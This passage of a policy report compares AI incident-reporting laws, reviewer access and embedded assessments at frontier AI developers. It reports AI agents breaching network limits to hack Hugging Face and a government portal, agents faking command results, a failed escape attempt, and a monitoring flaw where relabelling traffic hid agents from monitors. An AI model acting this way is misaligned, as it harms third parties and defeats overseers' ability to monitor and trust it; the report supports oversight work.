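| US guidance: control incident | Voluntary; public details as early as feasible | Yes | Yes, if the actions were "significant" |
| California: critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Arguable, on deception alone | Apparently not |
| New York: critical safety incident (from January 2027) | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for the same dangers | Arguable, as in California | Apparently not |
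| EU code: serious incident | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably, if the duty covers the models involved | Doubtful |

The verdicts in the table are the author's, and no regulator has published a ruling on either case. The Hugging Face case is easy to judge under the US guidance because hundreds of agents defeated OpenAI's network limits and attacked another company without instructions. In the Medicare case, the agent mainly broke the portal's limits rather than OpenAI's, but a request to research medical spending surely implies a rule against hacking a government server. The Australian government called the impact relatively minor, so OpenAI could argue that the actions weren't significant, but that argument would be weak because the definition is about the agent's actions rather than the damage.

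Three of California's four incident categories don't cover the Hugging Face attack because nobody has reported a death, an injury or anything near $1 billion in damage. The fourth category is deception of the developer. METR found that some agents had faked the results of their commands, while OpenAI said that no attempt it observed had affected the logs used by its monitors. The category excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but that exception probably doesn't apply because the attack happened during ExploitGym, which was designed to measure hacking skill. OpenAI could still dispute that the faking was meant to subvert its monitoring or that it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

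The Medicare case fits none of the four. The agent injured nobody, and published accounts don't describe it deceiving OpenAI.

Under EU rules, the Hugging Face attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. But most of the agents' work came from an internal model that OpenAI never planned to release, and OpenAI could argue that the reporting duty doesn't cover a model it never put on the European market. The Medicare breach is hard to call serious under those rules, because it affected an Australian agency and exposed aggregate statistics and file names.

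California's definition of a safety incident may have missed the Hugging Face break-in, the year's best-documented break-in by AI agents, and a rule that narrow won't give reviewers much of a record. The New York State Senate's earlier text was wider. It counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face break-in would have had a good chance of qualifying, but the legislature has since replaced that definition with California's.

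By contrast, three of the four triggers in the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, including loss of control of a model, require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That seems a better threshold for learning about controls, but Congress would need to say how much loss of control counts, or companies will have to guess.

### When the clock starts

If all three legal regimes had covered the Medicare breach and OpenAI had first known of it on 12 August, New York's deadline would have fallen on 15 August, the EU's five-day deadline on 17 August and California's on 27 August. All three dates are before 10 September, New York's by 26 days.

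A reporting requirement would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI found the breach, because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Neal Swaelens, chief executive of Manifold Security, who argues that mandatory reporting must come with oversight of agents as they run, so that companies catch incidents when they happen. A reporting deadline without a monitoring requirement could even give companies a reason to monitor less.

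New York's starting point for the disclosure deadline is harder for a company to delay than a formal finding. The company can postpone the meeting at which it would declare an incident, but it can't easily deny having read the evidence that made one likely.

The reports would also have gone to officials in Sacramento, New York or Brussels rather than to Services Australia. California's reporting rules let the state share reports with the federal government and state agencies, and New York's rules let that state share them with other government bodies. Neither state's incident-reporting section requires the developer to notify the company or agency that its model attacked, unless that body is the appropriate authority in an emergency. Other laws, such as those on personal data, may require this in some cases. A duty to notify victims directly would be more useful here than a shorter deadline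 for reporting to a regulator.

The developer should notify a victim as soon as it has identified them and can describe what the agent reached, preferably within a day or two. The notice can be short and say what remains uncertain. The report to government can follow within days, and a public account can wait until the victim has fixed the vulnerability, as long as someone sets a deadline for publishing it.

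### What a useful report contains

| Item | What it lets a reviewer check |
|---|---|
| Timeline | How long the agent ran unnoticed, and how quickly the developer stopped it and told others |
| Model and stage | Whether the developer is about to release this model or a close relative |
| Limits in force | Whether the agent defeated a limit, or staff had set it wrongly or left it off |
| Transcripts | Whether the developer's account of the agent's actions and reasoning is fair |
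| Cause | Why the agent acted as it did, besides which flaw it used |
| Affected parties | Whether everyone whose systems the agent entered has heard about it |
| Corrective steps | Whether they would have stopped the same sequence of actions |
| Number of runs searched | How much a small number of known incidents can prove |

The EU code requires a timeline, the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the model's involvement, a root-cause analysis and corrective actions, according to the Future of Life Institute. California and New York require much less. Their forms must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model.

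Transcripts matter because investigators may not be able to reproduce an incident. AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, as participants noted at a NIST workshop covered in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. But transcripts can also contain passwords, personal data or a victim's private code. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that workshop participants identified this tension but did not resolve it. A developer could give the full transcript to the victim and a trusted reviewer, and publish an edited version with a note explaining the removals.

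A first report may get the cause wrong, as Anthropic concluded it had done in its own July account. The EU code allows for this by requiring updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. California and New York let developers amend their reports but don't require them to.

A count of incidents means little unless the company also discloses how many runs it searched. Anthropic found its first three incidents only by searching 141,006 runs, and that search still missed a fourth. A company that searched no runs would have reported no incidents and looked safer to anyone who compared only the totals.

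Developers also need to state what they are counting. Lebanon24 reports six incidents in the same 141,006 evaluations, presumably because it counts separately the four runs of Opus 4.7 that broke into one company. Six runs would be about one in 23,500. That rate applies only to hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, not to ordinary work. Developers should also explain how they searched for incidents, since an automated scan for network connections won't find the same events as a person reading transcripts.

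### Reasons to keep quiet

A detailed report can help attackers. If OpenAI had published the Medicare flaw before Services Australia took the portal offline, anyone could have tried to exploit it. This is a good reason to delay publishing the technical details, but not to delay telling the victim, who should hear first. California and New York also exempt incident reports from public-records requests.

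But confidentiality makes review harder. California will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year from 2027, and New York will do so from 2028. There are so few frontier developers that officials may have to remove almost everything useful to keep a company's identity secret. An outside reviewer would need the original reports, and the simplest way to get them is to require the developer to hand over copies before a release.

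Companies also fear lawsuits. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, though the law firm adds that it "remains to be seen" whether this will hold in practice. New York's Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations of the Act itself. But neither rule gives a developer immunity, so a victim could still sue under other laws and might use the report to show what the company knew.

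The National Law Review advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. This is understandable, but it could leave a reviewer with only a summary while the evidence stays in the lawyers' files. A law could require developers to disclose the facts and transcripts while protecting their lawyers' advice.

At the NIST workshop in May, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. In its slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it also warned against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger legal reporting duties. A company may stop giving informal warnings if it expects every one to become a formal case. Follow-up reports largely solve the problem of short deadlines. Keeping informal sharing legally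 separate would help with the second problem, provided companies can't use it to avoid mandatory reports.

The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure puts honest developers at a disadvantage. OpenAI and Anthropic attracted much of the year's bad publicity partly because they searched their records and published what they found. Penalties for failing to report can offset some of this disadvantage. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones, but those are small sums for a frontier developer, and the state can't prove a violation unless someone discovers the incident.

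Another approach is to protect people who report near-misses, as US aviation does. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others about events that could have led to accidents. Its staff remove identifying details before sharing the lessons, and the regulator generally can't use the reports to punish the people who filed them. Someone who promptly reports an accidental violation can often avoid a penalty as well. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

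An AI version could encourage companies to report events like the failed escape attempt of 8 May, which no outsider would otherwise have known about. The UK government plans legal changes that would include identifying and reporting "serious incidents and near misses", according to Infosecurity Magazine, but it is still working out many of the details. The US guidance includes a request for near-miss reports, but it is voluntary, so it can't grant immunity to companies that send them.

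The comparison with aviation has limits. Removing a pilot's name can hide one person among many thousands, but a description of an unusual training system might identify one of a handful of AI companies. Voluntary reports also show what kinds of things go wrong but not how often, because nobody knows how many events went unreported. The protection should cover only near-misses. Once an agent has entered someone else's system, the owner needs to know, even if disclosure harms the developer.

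## How much access does a reviewer need?

An incident report, like a system card, is the developer's own account, and reviewers can check only as much of it as their access allows. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of the traffic from its internal agents. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on the hacking tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. To find that gap, a reviewer would have needed access to the monitoring system or to a record of which runs it covered, because neither the published figure nor tests of the finished model would have shown it.

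### What each level of access can check

The table compares five levels of access across the five objects of review. Each level adds to the ones above it. The entries are the author's judgement.

| Access | The model | Development environment | Containment | Monitoring | Incident disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Read the developer's results | Read its policies | Read its claims | Read its claims | Compare its account with the victim's |
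| Queries to the model | Test what customers get | Nothing more | Nothing more | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| A version with reduced safeguards | Measure its abilities more fully | Nothing more | Nothing more | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| Internal records and staff | Check how the developer tested it | Check approvals, permissions and training tasks | Check designs and past failures | Check alerts and responses | Compare reports with internal logs |
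| Work inside the company | Test checkpoints during training | Watch it in use | Attack the sandboxes | Try to evade the live monitors | Search for unreported incidents |

Someone with only public documents can spot weak methods and contradictions but has to trust the developer's factual claims. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and noted that this part relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used models. METR saw some of this evidence directly, while the public got only summaries. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold the evidence from the public.

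Reviewers who can query the model can produce their own scores instead of depending on the developer's. They still have to trust that the company will release the version they tested.

A version with reduced safeguards gives a better measure of ability, but it also moves some of the danger to the evaluator. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of a test. An evaluator with access to such a version still learns nothing about the developer's own controls. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident.

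A reviewer with access to internal records and staff can examine how the company works. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. But the reviewer has to trust that the records are complete, and they may not be, even when nobody is hiding anything. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because of resets and runs that ended early.

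Records also can't reveal a fault that the company doesn't know about. METR's David Rein had access to the system itself when he attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring in March. Anthropic monitored only traffic that its software labelled as coming from Claude Code, its coding tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and hid it from the monitors. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Another bug, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours, left subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task, entirely unmonitored. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks on a similar test at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities.

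The access a reviewer needs depends on the claim being checked. A log of approvals will usually show who allowed a training run to resume. But someone has to try to get past the monitors to find out whether they would catch an agent that was trying to hide.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI audit" to mean both verifying a developer's claims and evaluating its practices against standards. An audit could confirm that OpenAI's monitoring figure was true and still find the monitoring inadequate because it didn't cover the agents most likely to do damage.

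The relevant standards include regulations, industry best practice and the company's own stated policies. Since the industry has agreed on few standards, auditors will probably rely on company policies for now. This favors companies with vague policies, which are harder to break.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions, not how safe the company is. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. This level was the best existing practice in January 2026, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. The second level requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a review that covers the whole organisation. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.

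The top two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level. Any audit possible today therefore relies on the developer being honest to some degree, however many documents the auditor reads.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. A conclusion about monitoring might hold for a company's coding agents but become misleading when the company introduces a new kind of agent. An auditor who has left won't know about the change, which is one argument for keeping an auditor at the company.

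### Seven questions for an assessor on site

In work separate from the list of 15 questions about internal models, Charnock, Williams and their co-authors define an embedded assessment as one in which the assessor gets roughly the access that an employee doing similar risk work would get, usually while working in the company's offices. They set out seven questions that a developer and an assessor need to settle.

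| Question | What they recommend |
|---|---|
| What should assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment |
| How should they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents together, with reasons given for any refusal |
| How long should it last? | Continuously |
| When should it take place? | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
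| What terms should apply? | Terms agreed in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection |
| What should they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter, under the assessor's editorial control |
| Who should hear serious concerns? | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or another oversight body |

They chose the three subjects in the first row because outsiders have almost no other way to examine them. For monitoring, an assessor would check whether it covers the agents that matter, whether it detects harmful behaviour and whether anyone acts on an alert in time. METR's test at Anthropic dealt with the first two, and OpenAI failed on the third in June.

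To test security controls, assessors could tell capable models to try to escape from the company's real sandboxes and see how long it takes anyone to notice. They could also compare each agent's permissions with what its task requires. As far as Charnock and colleagues know, no embedded assessment has included this. It should be a high priority, given how often containment failed in 2026.

Alignment is on the list partly because a model can change during training in ways that its final version doesn't reveal. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model voiced awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator who received only the final model would have missed the rise. A developer's own tests can also miss serious problems. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model called "Hacker-Opus", although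 the model showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

The three subjects cover most of the five objects of review, but they cover incident disclosure only indirectly, through the logs an assessor would read. This omission seems easy to fix, because an assessor who already has the logs could sample them for events the company should have reported but didn't.

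### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. The evaluators would have ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access.

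Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. It has also given six METR researchers employee-level access. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, so Accenture apparently has less access.

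OpenAI's four assessors, announced on 16 November, have narrower assignments.

| Assessor | Access | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers with access close to an employee's | Anthropic can have narrow categories of information removed from reports |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models subvert controls | OpenAI selects the staff they may question |
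| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing published about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

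OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem allowed to talk to employees. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

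Employees may also hesitate to talk. thezvi notes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. He suggests that the firings could discourage others. He also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Amodei had presented such checks as a main purpose of embedding evaluators.

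The pilots are still worth having. Apollo's pilot will examine what training rewarded, which OpenAI excluded from METR's summer investigation. Reviewers can settle that kind of question in a narrow assessment, but they can't find problems in parts of the company that nobody has asked them to examine.

### Who pays, who publishes and who can refuse

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it model access and free usage, according to METR's *Featured Research* page. Transluce is also unpaid, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic, by contrast, will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, an objection that applies to Accenture. Accenture could still do careful work,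 but outsiders would have less reason to believe a favorable report from it than one from METR.

Free access can also compromise evaluators, because those who depend on it have a reason not to displease the company that provides it. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial relationships and for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also recommend exploring payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the company under review.

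Evaluators' rights to publish vary widely, even among those working with the same company. At Anthropic's lowest tier, evaluators such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio need permission to publish. METR doesn't need permission, and Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

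At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because an internal model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority will still read them.

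Readers sometimes can't check what an assessor has left out of a report. METR used confidential information from four developers in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and says that, except where noted, it left out nothing important to its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues point out that some supporting context was removed without any mark to show where. Readers have to trust METR that this context didn't matter, much as METR has to trust a developer about records it never saw.

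The developer can also refuse access. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who works on site and decides on every request for more access. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the board committee, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Publishing the refusals is a useful protection, because readers would learn something from a pattern of them even if they never saw the material.

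Government evaluators depend on goodwill too. AISI tests models under voluntary agreements, so a company can stop sharing them without breaching the agreements or any British law that compels testing. AISI's access may also depend on the US government. News reports in September 2026 said the White House had asked firms to withhold new models from British testers. Testing resumed in October. Such an interruption could happen however well AISI does its job, and even a short one could matter when a release is weeks away. An evaluator with a legal right of access in one country could still lose access to a model developed in another.

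### What a company's own auditors can do

The internal audit department is an existing model for a reviewer with broad access to a company. Its staff check governance, risk management and internal controls, and report directly to the board rather than to the managers they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes how this might work at an AI developer, at three levels.

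Model audits test a model's abilities and safeguards. They give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls, logging and incident response, stay valid for longer and need ordinary security skills. Governance audits, which examine matters such as who can approve or override a release, cost the least and stay valid the longest.

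Internal auditors could take over much of the routine work. They can see trade secrets without the information leaving the company, and they can return as often as the board likes. Some of the work requires the authority to get answers but no expertise in AI, such as finding out what managers knew when they restarted a run.

But an internal auditor can't give outsiders independent evidence. The findings go to a board that may want the release to go ahead, and the public may never hear of them. A company can hire outside specialists to work under an internal chief auditor, or outsource the whole function. Either option eases concerns about independence but lets more people see sensitive information. An outside assessor would still have to check a sample of the work, though good internal auditing would save them a good deal of time.

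### The price of a desk

The most obvious drawback of embedding assessors is that they overhear conversations and see screens, so they learn secrets, including ones nobody meant to show them. Yet on-site work can be safer than remote access of the same depth, which requires the company to open sensitive systems over the internet to someone whose own network may be insecure. On site, the company supplies the laptop and can log what the assessor does. Inspectors from the European Central Bank, for example, work in lockable rooms at the banks they visit, with read-only access to systems.

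Companies can also vet assessors, as many secure facilities do with visitors, but a company might use vetting to keep out its sharpest critics. States must similarly consent to each international nuclear inspector, so a right to object isn't disqualifying in itself. It would help if companies had to give their reasons in writing and the assessor could publish the number of people rejected.

Lawyers will worry about what an assessor writes down, because a court can order a company to hand it over. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. OpenAI has particular reason to worry because California sued it in November over what the state calls a loss of control of its models, ITPro reports. But an assessment is of little use to anyone outside the company if it can't include embarrassing findings. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreed procedures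 for handling court orders, but they accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk.

It is harder to find enough qualified people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a team that size to use most of its capacity keeping up with what it receives. Six people can't cover everything, but Rein found serious faults on his own by concentrating on one system. AI tools can help with the reading, but not yet reliably. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, said the analysis he got from AI agents was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

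Assessors who stay a long time may also grow close to their hosts. They eat lunch with the people whose work they criticise, and some will hope for a job there. American regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant and rotate them, and certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have examined. Both rules have drawbacks in a field this small, because a waiting period puts off recruits and rotation removes people just as they have learned where the weak points are. For evaluators who can't spare the staff to rotate, Charnock and colleagues suggest periodic reviews of the findings by fellow evaluators who don't work at the company.

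## Which activities do binding laws cover?

METR and Apollo are working inside AI companies at the companies' invitation, but a law can compel a company to let people in or at least answer questions. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed such a law for developers of the most capable models. These laws mostly require developers to assess their models' risks, document how they manage them and report serious incidents. It is less clear how far the laws cover a model that nobody outside the company can use yet.

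### Publishing a policy, following it and proving it

Suppose a company promises in its safety policy to pause a training run after any alert about an agent leaving its sandbox, until a senior manager has looked at the alert. An alert comes in, and the engineer on duty lets the run continue.

If the law only requires a company to publish a policy, a company that publishes one and then fails to follow it has not broken the law. If the law also requires the company to follow the policy, the company has broken the law, but the state has to discover the violation, and the evidence is in an alert log that only the company can see. Requiring the company to have an outsider verify its compliance gives that outsider access to the log.

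California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must also explain how the developer uses outside assessors, but a developer that rarely uses any could just say so.

If the law requires developers to follow their own policies, a company that promises to pause at every alert takes on a legal risk that a competitor promising "appropriate action" avoids. SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework, including by dropping a promise it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

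### California before release

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or has started a training run that will pass that mark. A developer therefore comes under the law before its model is finished. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer's framework must cover how it tests for catastrophic capabilities, protects the weights of unreleased models, and decides whether a model is safe enough to release or to use extensively inside the company. It must also address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. When the developer releases a model, it publishes a report summarising its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services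 a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

So the law covers activities inside the company, but the company decides most of what the state will learn about them. SB 53 doesn't specify what the quarterly summaries must contain, and Charnock and colleagues wrote their 15 questions to fill that gap. The law also doesn't define internal use, so OpenAI could argue that the hacking test behind the Hugging Face attack didn't count as use.

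Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. This exception seems fair, but it means the ban does little to catch honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's belief that Claude was offline.

### Europe's duties depend on the market

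The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These provisions have applied to developers of new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

Article 55 contains the main duties. A provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use. The provider must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents. Article 55 requires these activities directly, whereas SB 53 mostly has companies describe their own approach.

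The enforcement powers are stronger too. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents. The Commission can have the model evaluated, with access to source code if necessary, and can order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Act's coverage before release is less clear. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, yet Article 55 covers risks that stem from development. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, the first stage of training. On that reading, a company that plans to sell a model in Europe must deal with the risks during training, but a company that never sells the model there may have no such duty.

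A recital to the Act slightly narrows the exception for internal models. A model that a company uses for purely internal processes is exempt only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that an internal model that writes much of the code for the next commercial model is essential to a product. The argument would be much weaker for OpenAI's internal research model, which did most of the damage at Hugging Face during a test.

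### What the European code adds

Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show compliance some other way. This gives the code more force than an ordinary industry pledge.

The timetable starts before release. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The code's safety and security chapter gives the company four weeks from that notice to prepare a written framework, and requires it to evaluate the model at intervals during development. By the time of release, the company must also give the AI Office a report on the model. According to the wording quoted by Charnock and colleagues, the report includes the model's "use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". If a model trains or supervises other models, the report must therefore at least describe that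 use, although the code doesn't specify in how much detail.

Unlike SB 53, the chapter deals directly with containment. Its security measures include isolating models to stop them from copying their own weights out of the company. This is useful, but it addresses a narrower problem than the one seen in 2026, when agents attacked other people's servers without copying their weights out.

Under the code, independent evaluators should also test a model before release, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a suitable evaluator. These evaluators examine the model. The company assesses its own compliance with its framework, and the AI Office is the outside body with power to check it. In the example of the ignored alert, an evaluator testing the finished model would probably never see the log.

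### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely resembles SB 53. It has similar thresholds and also requires developers to publish and follow a framework and to report to the state on internal use. The law will have a dedicated office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which could make a difference if it hires people who know what to ask for. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

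The amendments also removed a provision, in the version the legislature passed in 2025, that barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have limited companies whatever their own policies allowed, but it applied only at release, so it wouldn't have stopped an internal test or a training run.

Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* describes Illinois' SB 315 and the New York law as similar frameworks that SB 53 inspired.

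### The laws side by side

In the table, "required" means that the law obliges a developer to act on that object of review. "Required only on paper" means that the developer must describe its approach but can largely choose it. "Absent" means that the law imposes no specific duty for that object. The verdicts are the author's. Illinois has no row because its law's general resemblance to California's isn't enough to fill in five separate cells.

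| Law | The model | Development environment | Containment | Monitoring | Incident disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act alone | Required | Required | Absent | Absent | Required |
| EU AI Act, for a company following the code | Required | Required | Required | Required only on paper | Required |
| California's SB 53 | Required only on paper | Required only on paper | Absent | Required only on paper | Required |
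| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Required only on paper | Required only on paper | Absent | Required only on paper | Required |

The European entries for the development environment apply only to models intended for the European market. The duties marked "Required" under incident disclosure also differ greatly, since California's and New York's definitions of an incident may exclude the Hugging Face attack.

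Containment has the weakest coverage of any column, as it did in the UK government's 2023 list of safety processes. A general duty to manage the risk of losing control of a model could cover sandboxes without mentioning them. But the regulator would then have to argue, probably after an accident, that a sensible developer would have checked whether its test machines could reach the internet. A rule requiring this check would be easier to follow and much easier to enforce.

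### California starts to build the verification

*Trust but Verify* explains why California began with disclosure. AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule might lock in a bad policy, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for better rules later, and it leaves precautions to the companies because they have most of the expertise.

A year after the law passed, the state still has to make basic decisions about how to carry it out. Carnegie's list includes which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information. The level of detail matters because if the state accepts a framework that promises only "appropriate" monitoring, the duty to comply with it will constrain the company very little.

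According to the report, California also needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies, fuller reports of serious incidents, and preparation for AI that fully automates AI research. Automated research is mostly a problem of internal deployment, because a company could automate its research without releasing anything.

The report is a guide to carrying out the law, so it doesn't cover how well companies have complied. Its contributors have different kinds of experience with the subject. After working on the report, Michael Chen moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports under the law, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar moved to Anthropic, one of the companies that write them.

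California has begun to address the shortage of verification through two auditor laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Governor Gavin Newsom has brought forward laws that create a registry of AI auditors and set standards for them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A registry helps companies find auditors and gives the public some way to judge them, but it doesn't by itself require any developer to be audited.

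On 18 November, eight days after Carnegie's report came out, a panel that Newsom had convened recommended closing that gap with mandatory testing by independent auditors. The state would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise.

The panel also wants California to consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. If the state assigned auditors, much of this pressure would go away, because an auditor who displeased one company could still be assigned to another.

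The panel recommends funding CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors. This works against its other recommendations, because making audits more expensive discourages companies from commissioning them. If audits were mandatory, the surcharge would do less harm, but companies would still have a reason to keep them short.

### The kill switch and the missing alarm

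The panel's most prominent proposal would let state officials order an emergency shutdown of an AI system if its developer refused to contain it. Developers now decide for themselves whether to stop, which supporters can rightly call a weakness.

But in the 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered their agents' break-ins at other companies only afterwards, and an official can't shut down something that even the developer hasn't noticed. The incidents don't show a developer refusing to contain an attack it knew its agents were carrying out. The power would have been more useful in late June, when OpenAI knew about the message board and let the run continue, but only if somebody had told the state.

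A less prominent recommendation would probably be more effective. It would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. A demonstration could reveal faults that a written procedure would not, such as agents that keep running on another cluster after the stop command.

The panel also wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and would let the government limit the use of AI to design AI. Both recommendations cover work done well before a model's public release. The panel would require incident reports within 48 hours instead of 15 days. It would also extend the state's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, who may know of ignored alerts and feel freer to report them.

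None of this is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills once they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. Meanwhile, the attorney general is suing to hold OpenAI legally responsible for harm already caused by its agents' attacks. The threat of damages could make companies more careful with training runs, but it wouldn't give reviewers access to them.

### A British regulator that could pause training

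The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* explains that British law applies to AI mainly after it is deployed and puts most of the responsibility on users. Regulators can't insist on testing a model before release or block one they consider too dangerous.

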